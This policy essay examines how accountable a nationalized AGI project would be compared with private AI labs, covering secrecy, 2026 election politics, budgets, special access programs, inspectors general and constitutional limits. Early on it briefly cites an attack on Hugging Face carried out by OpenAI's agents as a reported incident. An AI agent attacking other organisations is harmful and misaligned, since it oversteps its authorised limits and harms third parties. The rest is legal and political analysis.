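A nationalized project would also need data centers, and the government couldn't hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city. But it could hide the building's purpose, as it did near Pasco, where the land purchases attracted attention long before anyone outside the project understood the plant. It could also build on federal land, where local ballot measures generally wouldn't bind it. Residents could still complain about noise and higher bills, but they couldn't judge from either whether the AI inside was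 dangerous.

Wiblin thinks that two incidents did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Wiblin cites no poll of members, but if he is right, secrecy would have removed much of the reason for that support. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. As in the Medicare example, a classified project could have kept its part secret, and voters would have had nobody to blame. A researcher with a security clearance could also resign, but would risk prosecution for describing the classified evidence.

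Private labs also publicize AI by selling it. By Election Day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). They had used chatbots and heard executives warn about lost jobs. If private companies kept selling AI alongside a secret government project, this unease about AI would continue, and some of it might extend to the project. The midterms don't show that voters could judge a system that nobody outside the government had used.

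### Electing the people who write the rules

Elections constrain a private lab less directly than a nationalized project, because voters have to elect legislators who will pass a law, which an agency or court must then enforce against the company. Still, voters in 2026 readily connected a private industry to politicians. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere who ran against data centers and beat Republicans. Nationalization would make the president's responsibility more obvious, but voters were already willing to hold his party responsible for private companies.

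Several of the winners have proposed rules for the labs. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, will join the House. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence that would have to approve advanced systems before companies released them to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

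Passing such laws would be harder. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get 60 votes. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, 11 and 31 more than the Democrats have. Even if voters strongly support stricter rules at the polls, they could therefore have to wait until after the 2028 presidential election. A nationalized project would be easier to stop in one respect, because Congress doesn't need the president's agreement to refuse to fund it.

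Investigations don't need his signature either. Senator Ed Markey has promised to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Wiblin suggests that Congress require lab employees to say under oath what models they are training and whether they have withheld any embarrassing safety tests. Members could question companies in public and then campaign on the answers. Zegart found that this incentive was largely missing from intelligence oversight. But her point about committees guarding their jurisdictions already applies to AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because they wanted to protect their territory.

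### Industry money

The labs' executives and investors can also try to choose the people who will regulate them. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that wants light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its main rival, Public First, supports stricter rules, and its committee Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

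| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The win rates, which come from NDTV Profit, are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), an analysis The Intercept published days before the election found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

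Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic congressional primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million to help him. One race can't show that the money decided the result, particularly when the losing side had more outside support. Leading the Future also lost a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after strong objections from OpenAI employees.

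In the general election, the anti-regulation network spent more than $4 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulation. Elon Musk, whose companies include a frontier lab, spent more than $445 million on the election, far more than both networks combined, though he has many other interests in Washington. About $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

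So the money didn't buy the industry a friendly Congress, but it may still help the industry block particular bills, because opponents of regulation need only 41 senators or the president, while supporters need a House majority, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Voters who want stricter rules also depend partly on Anthropic's money to compete, and Anthropic has its own views about which rules it would accept.

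A federal agency can't fund a super PAC, so nationalization would remove the labs' most direct way of influencing elections. But the chip makers, builders and power companies supplying the project would have a great deal to lose if Congress canceled it, and their executives could still donate to candidates who promised to keep it going.

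## Budgets, inspectors general and presidential control

A federal agency can't lawfully spend money without a law permitting it, and much of that permission expires after a year. So if members of Congress couldn't agree about AGI, a government project would eventually run out of money, while a private lab could carry on.

### From authorization to audit

Congress would normally set up an open AGI agency by passing an authorization, a law that creates the agency, describes its work and often recommends how much to spend on it. An authorization doesn't provide any money, so the agency would also need an appropriation, and each year its director would have to defend a request for one before House and Senate subcommittees. Once the appropriation becomes law, the White House budget office releases the money in installments, the agency commits it by hiring people and signing contracts, and the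 Treasury pays the bills. Auditors check the accounts afterward, and the subcommittees can raise their findings with the director the next year.

The subcommittees can cut the budget or attach conditions to it. They might, for example, forbid the agency to train a larger model until it had finished certain safety tests. Conditions are more realistic than cancellation because the agency's money would be in a large bill that also funds popular programs. The president could veto any version that left the agency out, so members who wanted to end the project might have to shut down part of the government.

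Audits don't always have consequences either. The Pentagon failed each of its first eight annual audits, from 2018 to 2025, because auditors couldn't verify what it owned and spent, but its budget grew over the same period.

### Special access programs

If the project were a special access program at the Pentagon, far fewer people could ask about it. Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code forbids the Pentagon to start such a program until it has notified the defense committees and waited 30 days. These committees are each chamber's armed services and appropriations committees and the appropriations subcommittees on defense. The section also provides for yearly reports that briefly describe each program and give its milestones, past costs and estimated future costs. According to an official note in the code, a 2016 law set this reporting duty to end in December 2021, but the 30-day notice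 isn't on the list of expired duties.

The Federation of American Scientists (2013) describes three levels of secrecy for Pentagon programs. The Pentagon may admit that an acknowledged program exists. The existence of an unacknowledged program is classified, but the congressional committees still receive reports on it. For a waived program, the defense secretary decides that the usual report would harm national security and gives the information only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

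The Federation of American Scientists counts eight such members. The statute also lists the two defense subcommittees, which would bring the number to twelve. Either way, the group is about as small as the one that knew what the Manhattan Project's money was for, although half of today's group must come from the minority party. The members lead the committees that write the defense budget, so they could question the project's director and then cut its funding. But these busy legislators would have to judge the project without help from most of their colleagues, and few of them could tell a good safety test from a bad one.

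Section 119 lets the secretary leave information out of reports, but it doesn't mention waiving the 30-day notice. Read literally, it entitles the full committees to notice before even a waived program begins. The rule is looser for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, its administrator can also waive the notice and the wait. An AGI project might be placed in this agency because its laboratories already run some of the government's largest supercomputers.

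The project's place in the secret budget would also affect which committees oversee it and which reporting rules apply. The Congressional Research Service (1989) distinguished intelligence programs from the Pentagon's other special access programs, and the intelligence committees take the lead on intelligence. A civilian department might fall under another rule, the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*, which requires yearly reports from the departments it covers.

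Some evidence suggests that limited access makes programs worse. The Federation of American Scientists attributes part of the mismanagement of past special access programs to their secrecy, citing the A-12, a naval aircraft that the Pentagon abandoned after spending billions of dollars. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was "adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support". Complaints have since become rarer and management more standardized, but the Federation admits that outsiders cannot tell whether the programs are more successful. Officials may also choose secrecy for convenience. Inside Defense reports that James Woolsey, as under secretary of the Navy in the 1970s, often sought secret status for purchases solely to get around the normal rules.

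### A project too large to hide

A project on the scale of private AI spending would be hard to keep in this part of the budget. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of that is for AI, though some pays for ordinary cloud computing. Congress appropriates roughly $1.8 trillion a year through the annual process, so matching the four companies would take about 40 percent of that. Their planned spending is also nearly seven times the $106 billion the government disclosed for all its intelligence work in fiscal 2024. Even a project a tenth of that size would cost about three times as much as NASA.

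Congress would have to debate a sum like that in public, so voters and most members would know that the project existed, though not necessarily how it spent the money.

Annual funding also suits this kind of project badly. Chip orders and power plants take years, and a supplier won't build a factory for a budget that may lapse in September. Congress already gives the Pentagon two years to commit research money and three years for most equipment. In July 2025, it provided about $150 billion for defense in one law, most of it available until September 2029. If Congress paid for AGI this way, it would vote once, and the project might be finished before the money expired. A shorter limit might not give Congress much more control, because a training run can start and end between two yearly votes.

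### When a president refuses to spend

Congress can refuse money more easily than it can make a president spend it. Richard Nixon impounded, or declined to spend, appropriations on a large scale, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel spending has to ask Congress. He may hold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides, and has to release it if Congress doesn't agree. GAO judges whether an administration has broken the act, and its head, the comptroller general, can sue, though this has happened only once, in 1975.

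In July 2025 Congress approved Trump's request to cancel about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting. In late August he asked to cancel another $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress's 45-day review period ended. GAO considers this tactic, called a pocket rescission, illegal. Aid groups sued, but in September the Supreme Court let the administration hold back about $4 billion while the case continued. Its brief order found that the 1974 Impoundment Control Act probably prevented private groups from bringing that kind of suit. In a case brought by other plaintiffs, a federal judge ordered the administration in February 2026 to resume payments for a rail tunnel between New York and New Jersey, after a freeze of about four months had halted construction.

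If Congress gave an AGI project billions for safety research, the president could therefore leave that money unspent while releasing the money for training on time. University researchers who lost their grants would complain, but in a special access program, the only people who noticed might be a few legislators and some contractors who wanted more business from the same agency.

Presidents can also use money that Congress meant for something else. The government bought its stake in Intel with funds that Congress had provided to subsidize chip production, and Congress never voted on whether the government should become a part-owner. During the shutdown in the fall of 2025, the Pentagon paid troops with money appropriated for research. A president determined to keep an AGI project running through a budget fight would probably look for similar funds.

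### A lab that pays its own way

All of this assumes a nationalized lab needs the money. The leading private labs take in tens of billions of dollars a year from subscriptions and business customers, and a government lab could sell the same services.

By default, a nationalized AGI project couldn't keep the money it earned. Federal law requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, and they need an appropriation to spend it. But Congress often makes exceptions, and the Supreme Court has put few limits on them. In 2024 the Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote. It ruled 7–2 that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes an agency may spend it on.

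| Agency | Main source of money | What Congress keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Interest on the securities it owns | Power to change the law, but no yearly vote |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Transfers from the Federal Reserve | A legal cap, which Congress cut by nearly half in 2025 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Electricity sales and borrowing | A $30 billion limit on debt |
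| Postal Service | Postage | A limit on borrowing and rules about service |
| Patent and Trademark Office | Applicants' fees | A yearly vote on how much of the fees it may spend |

The Tennessee Valley Authority is the closest match, because it sells a product and builds expensive plants to make it. In 1959 Congress let it finance its power system with bonds. It later planned 17 nuclear reactors because it expected demand to keep growing, but by 1984 it had canceled eight of them, leaving its electricity customers with much of the bill. Yearly votes might not have prevented this, since Congress voted for the A-12 every year until the Pentagon canceled it. But they would have given members a regular occasion to ask whether the TVA needed 17 reactors.

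A self-funded lab would have to please its customers, so it would face some of the market pressure that a government project usually lacks. It would also have a private lab's reasons to release models early. The Patent and Trademark Office's arrangement is better for accountability because applicants pay for the work, but Congress still decides each year how much the office may spend.

A classified lab can't advertise, but it could fund itself by selling to the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies through a revolving fund, an account that an agency refills by charging for its services. The Pentagon already runs large funds of this kind for supplies and maintenance. Congress would still vote on the customers' budgets, but payments to the lab would be spread across them as operating expenses. The project could stay secret and grow without any committee voting on its total budget, which makes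 it a more worrying case than a public chatbot business.

Self-funding also does not protect an agency from the president. In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom Trump had made acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter. That spring Trump fired enough directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority to leave its board without a quorum, though its power plants kept running.

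### What an inspector general can and can't do

Congress created most inspectors general through a 1978 law passed after Watergate. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) describes them as independent and nonpartisan officials who look for waste, fraud and abuse. They report to both the agency's head and Congress. This is useful because the head can fix a problem quickly, and Congress can find out if the head doesn't. Inspectors general can issue subpoenas, but they can't order an agency to stop what it is doing.

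An agency head normally can't block an inspector general's work. The Inspector General Act, as posted by the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG), forbids the head to prevent any audit, investigation or subpoena. But it makes exceptions for the departments where an AGI project would most likely go. The defense secretary can prohibit an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence or certain criminal investigations. A fifth category, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, is any other matter whose disclosure "would constitute a serious threat to national security". A secretary could put almost everything about a military AGI project in that category, including the results of its safety tests.

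The inspector general must report any use of this power to Congress, as PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Inspector General* notes, so the secretary can stop an inquiry but can't lawfully hide having done so. The attorney general and the treasury secretary have similar powers, but the energy secretary's is narrower. According to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the energy secretary can withhold intelligence and restricted nuclear information, but must explain the decision in writing to the inspector general within seven days. The inspector general must then send a statement to Congress. Model weights aren't nuclear information, so an inspector general at the Energy Department might have better access than one at the Pentagon, unless officials treated the whole project as intelligence.

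Agencies can obstruct an inspector general without using any of these powers. The campaign group Public Citizen reports that the Department of Homeland Security denied or revoked its inspector general's access to at least eight databases. In one case, the inspector general wrote that the department was impeding a criminal investigation "with national security implications".

### The removals of January 2025

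Presidents have always been able to fire inspectors general, but they have to tell Congress. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* reports that Trump removed five permanent or acting inspectors general in 2020, apparently to retaliate for critical reports or to prevent investigations. Congress responded in 2022 with a stricter rule that requires a president to give 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons for a removal.

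On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* recounts that they received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", after which their agencies cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks. Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, and seven of the others sued in February.

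In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, as Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* reports, but she refused to reinstate any of the eight. She reasoned that Trump could give the required notice and fire them again 30 days later, and that losing 30 days of work wasn't an irreparable harm. She didn't formally decide the merits or whether they should get back pay, because she was waiting for the Supreme Court to rule on a related case. In July 2026 the two sides were still preparing to ask for summary judgment.

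The 2022 rule therefore did very little when a president ignored it. The Senate didn't get its explanation, and CBS News reported that by the time of the ruling Trump had nominated replacements at five of the agencies and the Senate had confirmed one of them. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that the court found the violation obvious but decided the watchdogs couldn't be reinstated. They might eventually win money, but that wouldn't restart an investigation that somebody else had dropped.

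### Trump v. Slaughter

The related case was about Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump fired in March 2025. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners in this way. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone else who uses that power must be removable at will.

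One proposal for making a national project more independent would be to give it to a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms. After *Slaughter*, those terms probably wouldn't protect members from being removed by the president. The Court did protect Federal Reserve governors in a separate case the same day, but it relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AGI commission wouldn't have.

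Agencies that use no executive power at all may be an exception. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) quotes the majority as leaving that part of the old precedent in place. A laboratory that only did research could try to argue that it qualified, since it wouldn't write regulations or prosecute anyone. The argument would be much harder to make for a project that ran cyber operations or supplied the military.

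The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests some ways for Congress to limit a president's influence without limiting removals. Congress could require Senate confirmation for more posts, a quorum before a commission acts, or supermajority votes. If a president fired the other party's members, a strict quorum rule could prevent the commission from approving anything until the Senate confirmed replacements. Such a rule would work best for decisions that need a formal vote, such as releasing a model. It wouldn't necessarily stop staff from continuing a training run that the commission had already approved.

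*Slaughter* also left open how far Congress can protect inferior officers, who work under a superior below the president, from being fired. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the first district court to consider the question upheld their protections. Congress never required a president to have good cause for firing inspectors general, only to give notice and reasons. The administration argues that even this requirement intrudes on the president's constitutional powers, and *Slaughter* strengthens that argument without settling it.

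### Whether presidential control is enough

Chief Justice John Roberts defended the decision by writing that subordinates whom the president can remove remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). This is a serious argument for anyone who worries about Glennon's network of security managers. A project director whom nobody, including voters, could remove might hide a failed safety test from the president and keep the job.

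In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the majority had turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". This concern applies more strongly to a secret AGI project than to the Federal Trade Commission. Companies and consumers can see what the Commission does and complain about it, so voters can learn about its failures even if the president has replaced every commissioner. In a classified project, most of the people who know about a failure would work for the president. If he can fire anyone who reports it, voters will have to judge him using only the information he lets them have.

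The power to fire inspectors also matters less to Roberts's argument than the power to fire directors. An inspector general can't train a model or cancel a test, so a president who can't remove a critical one still controls the project. Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, disagrees in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*. He argues that at-will removal is the overwhelming default under the Constitution and that its narrow exceptions don't cover inspectors general. A practical worry also supports his side, since an inspector nobody could remove might be lazy or partisan.

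But the 2022 rule still let the president fire any inspector general for any reason, as long as he told Congress the reason and waited a month. That is about as mild a requirement as Congress could impose, and following it would have delayed Trump by only 30 days. The freedom to fire inspectors general doesn't make a president more accountable to voters if he won't explain why he fired them. For inspectors general, the case against relying on presidential control seems much stronger, even if Roberts is right about the people who run programs.

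GAO is harder for a president to silence because it belongs to Congress, and only Congress can remove the comptroller general during the 15-year term. GAO has shown that it can test frontier models, and it could do the same inside a government project if it had access. But it can't sue for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence, and a president could designate much of an AGI project that way.

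## Constitutional rights that bind government but not companies

Firing an inspector general or cutting a budget takes a president or a majority in Congress, but someone who thinks the government has violated her constitutional rights can go to court without either. Most constitutional rights, however, restrain only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. The First Amendment, for example, prevents a city from banning a book but not a shop from refusing to sell it.

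Sometimes a company's conduct counts as the government's. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) gives three examples: when the company does something that governments have traditionally and exclusively done, when the government compels the company's action, and when the two act together. Very few activities meet the first condition. Running an election does, but supplying electricity doesn't, and developing AI almost certainly wouldn't, because private companies have done so much of it.

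### What a government chatbot couldn't do to its users

If a nationalized project sold a chatbot to the public and closed a customer's account because she had called for the president's impeachment, she would have a strong First Amendment claim. The government generally can't withhold a benefit to punish someone's opinions. A private lab could lawfully do the same in most of the country, although a few places, including Washington, D.C., forbid businesses to discriminate by political affiliation.

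The First Amendment would place fewer limits on what the chatbot told her. When the government speaks for itself, it can choose which views to express. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Halleck*, gives the example of specialty license plates. Government lawyers could argue that a public chatbot's answers are government speech too. If courts agreed, the woman could keep her account, but officials could train the model to defend the president whenever she asked about him.

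The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and often requires a warrant. A private lab can search its users' chat logs for signs of crime, if its terms of service and privacy law allow it, and voluntarily give what it finds to the police. Government employees who searched the same logs for the same purpose might need a warrant. In the closest recent precedent, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they had Google hand over location data for phones within 150 meters of a credit union around the time it was robbed.

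Government lawyers had long argued that people give up their constitutional privacy in anything they voluntarily share with a company. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court declined to apply that rule mechanically to the enormous amount of location data that phones produce, according to Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment*. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* suggests that defense lawyers may be able to extend the Court's reasoning to search histories. Chat logs can be at least as revealing, so they would be a natural next step, but *Chatrie* was only about location data.

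Nationalization would complicate users' Fourth Amendment claims, because they would be sending their words to the government itself. The Supreme Court said in 1878 that officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter in the mail, which supports the user's claim. But a letter is addressed to someone other than the government, and a person who confides in a government informer generally has no Fourth Amendment claim when the informer repeats what they said. The project could also require users to consent to searches before they opened an account.

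The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which usually means notice and some kind of hearing. The Fourteenth Amendment imposes the same duty on states and cities, but neither amendment generally binds private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electric company had cut off a customer's power. The Supreme Court rejected her due process claim, even though the state heavily regulated the company and it had at least a partial monopoly.

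In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Willie and Mary Craft against a city-owned utility that had cut off their service five times during a mix-up over double bills. Mary Craft had missed work to visit the utility's offices, but nobody there could give her a satisfactory explanation. The Court held that before ending service, the utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them make their case to an employee who could correct it. It found that a lawsuit afterward was not an adequate substitute because the sums were usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

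A user whom a government chatbot wrongly flagged as a hacker could ask for the same treatment. But the Crafts won because Tennessee law let utilities end service only for cause, which gave customers a property interest in keeping it. If Congress allowed the AI project to close accounts at will, its users would probably have no such interest, and so no right to a hearing.

### How much ownership makes a company part of the government

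Michael Lebron made billboard displays about public issues. In 1992 he signed a contract for a large billboard in New York's Penn Station, but Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, rejected his advertisement because it was political. Amtrak argued that the First Amendment didn't apply to it. The law that created Amtrak said that it "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government".

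In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the justices ruled 8–1 that the First Amendment did apply. Under *Lebron*, a corporation is part of the government for this purpose if the government

- created it by special law,
- did so to further governmental objectives, and
- keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

The president directly appointed six of the nine members of Amtrak's board. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that if a government could escape the Constitution by forming a corporation, Louisiana could bring back segregated trains by running them through a state-owned Amtrak. Congress can decide whether a corporation has to follow the ordinary statutes that govern federal agencies, and it can take away the corporation's immunity from lawsuits. But the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress can't decide whether the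 Constitution binds the corporation.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, the lone dissenter, would have asked whether the government had influenced the particular decision to reject the advertisement. She thought it hadn't, because Amtrak had inherited its advertising policy from the private Pennsylvania Railroad. Her approach would give users of a nationalized chatbot much less protection, since they would have to show that an official had influenced each decision they challenged.

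In *Halleck*, two producers sued the private nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run Manhattan's public access television channels. State rules required the nonprofit to accept programs first-come, first-served, but it had suspended the producers, who had made a film criticizing it. The Court decided 5–4 that they had no First Amendment claim, because licenses, contracts, subsidies, monopolies and heavy regulation don't by themselves make a company a state actor. According to *Lights, Camera, State Action*, the ruling largely ended the possibility of First Amendment claims against platforms such as Twitter. The ruling would also protect a private AI lab, even one with large Pentagon contracts.

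Public stakes in AI companies fall on both sides of this line. The smallest are the 5 percent stakes that Altman suggested. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that they would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. OpenAI's stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, but it wouldn't make OpenAI part of the government. In 1824 the Supreme Court held that Georgia hadn't turned a bank into an arm of the state by owning a noncontrolling share of it. If the White House ordered OpenAI to ban a user, the ban could still be state action, but the user would have to prove that the White House gave the order.

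Sanders's proposed 50 percent stake is a harder case. Under his bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. Before Sanders introduced the bill, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reported that the government would also get equal representation on each company's board. Half the seats isn't a majority, and Congress didn't create OpenAI or Anthropic, so these companies would probably stay private under *Lebron*.

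The commission would be part of the government, so if it forced a company to ban users for their opinions, those users could argue that the government had compelled the ban. They would probably have no claim if the commission only failed to stop managers from banning them. A 50 percent stake might therefore let officials veto the most important decisions in AI without applying constitutional limits to most of the company's treatment of its users.

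One more public seat on each board would meet the third condition in *Lebron*, though not the first. It's unclear how much failing the first would matter. In 1902 Congress authorized the purchase of shares in the Panama Railroad, a private company chartered by New York, and the government became its sole owner. Scalia counted it as the first company in which the federal government appointed most of the directors, which suggests that a purchased company can become governmental too. But he also distinguished Amtrak from a private company whose stock the federal government owned temporarily.

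The Constitution would clearly bind a corporation that Congress created and wholly owned, like the Tennessee Valley Authority, whatever Congress called it. It is less clear whether the Constitution would bind a lab taken over in an emergency, even if the government had complete control. Federal officials put the mortgage company Fannie Mae into conservatorship in 2008, and in 2017 an appeals court held that it still wasn't a government actor because their control wasn't permanent. A president who seized a lab until a crisis passed could likewise argue for years that the government's control was temporary.

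### Winning the argument and getting nothing

Lebron didn't get his billboard. The case went back to the appeals court, which decided that Amtrak could keep political advertisements off that billboard as long as it didn't favor one side. Other plaintiffs have also won on the constitutional question without getting any remedy.

The Crafts could sue because an 1871 law, now known as section 1983, lets people seek damages from state and local officials who violate their rights. Congress has never passed a general equivalent for federal officials. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court still allowed a suit for damages against federal narcotics agents. It later allowed such suits in two more situations, the last in 1980, and has refused every request to expand the list since.

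*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) made another extension very unlikely. Robert Boule, who ran a bed-and-breakfast next to the Canadian border, said a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground and then retaliated for his complaint by prompting a tax audit. The Court decided that he couldn't sue the agent for damages for either act. It said judges shouldn't create a remedy if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to do so, and gave national security as one such reason. All nine justices rejected the retaliation claim, which closely resembles the one our chatbot user would bring against the official who closed her account.

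She couldn't get damages from the government either. Under sovereign immunity, the United States can't be sued for money unless Congress consents. Congress has consented to many suits over ordinary injuries, such as those from car accidents, but not to suits for damages over constitutional violations. A government corporation is often easier to sue. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the Tennessee Valley Authority had no blanket immunity when a man injured by one of its power lines sued it. But his claim was for ordinary negligence, and in 1994 the Court had refused to allow *Bivens* suits against federal agencies, even those that can otherwise be sued.

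Courts can still order the government to stop, because Congress has consented to many suits that don't ask for money. Such an order may be enough for the woman who lost her account, since she knows what happened and mainly wants the account back.

People whom the government has secretly searched have a harder time suing, because a court won't hear their case unless they can show that they were injured. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance program that they believed was intercepting their calls with people abroad. They lost 5–4 because they couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their calls or was certain to do so. A user of a government chatbot would know that the government had her conversations, but she usually wouldn't know whether an intelligence analyst had read them, and the state secrets privilege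 could keep her from finding out.

A criminal trial is one of the few ways people learn they were searched. Okello Chatrie could challenge the use of his location data because prosecutors had charged him with robbery. The trial judge found that the warrant for the data "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but still let prosecutors use the evidence, because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

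Customers can sue a private lab for breaking its contract or a privacy law, and they don't have to overcome sovereign immunity. But the lab writes the contract, which may limit damages and send disputes to private arbitration. Customers who lose access because of their opinions usually have no claim.

### Rights a lab would lose

Private labs have constitutional rights too. They can invoke the First Amendment if officials punish them for their views, the Fourth if investigators search their offices, and the Fifth if the government takes their property without paying for it.

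In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance and banking regulator, had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it because it promoted guns. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment, because officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. An AI lab could make the same argument if officials threatened its investors or customers because its chief executive had criticized the president. Anthropic made a retaliation claim when it sued over its dispute with the Pentagon. Damages are also hard to win in these cases. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from them because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

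These rights matter more as Washington gets more involved in the industry. Ziady reports that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled access to its most advanced models that month to comply with an export control directive. There may have been good security reasons for both. But a private lab that suspected a political motive could ask a judge to look into it, and the evidence might become public.

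A nationalized lab would have no free speech protection against the government because it would be part of the government. If the president ordered it to make its model friendlier to his party, its director could be fired for refusing. A private lab might be able to fight the order in court, although courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she wasn't prepared, at that stage of the case, to hold that they do.

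A minority public stake wouldn't end a lab's rights, but managers might become less willing to sue one of their largest shareholders.

Corporate rights can also hinder accountability. In 2024 an appeals court ordered a lower court to block parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because the law probably compelled them to speak. AI labs could challenge laws requiring them to publish safety reports on similar grounds. Congress could impose the same duty on a federal project without worrying about the project's free speech.

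### Buying data instead of demanding it

The limits on searches are weaker if the government can buy the information. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers, including data from phones in the United States, and didn't think it needed a warrant. The National Security Agency later acknowledged buying some records of Americans' internet use. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to ban many such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

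*Chatrie* may have made the agencies' position harder to defend. The Court held that police conducted a search when they "acquired" the location data, a word broad enough to include a purchase. But the police in that case used a warrant and didn't pay for the data, so government lawyers can argue that the ruling doesn't cover data sold on the open market.

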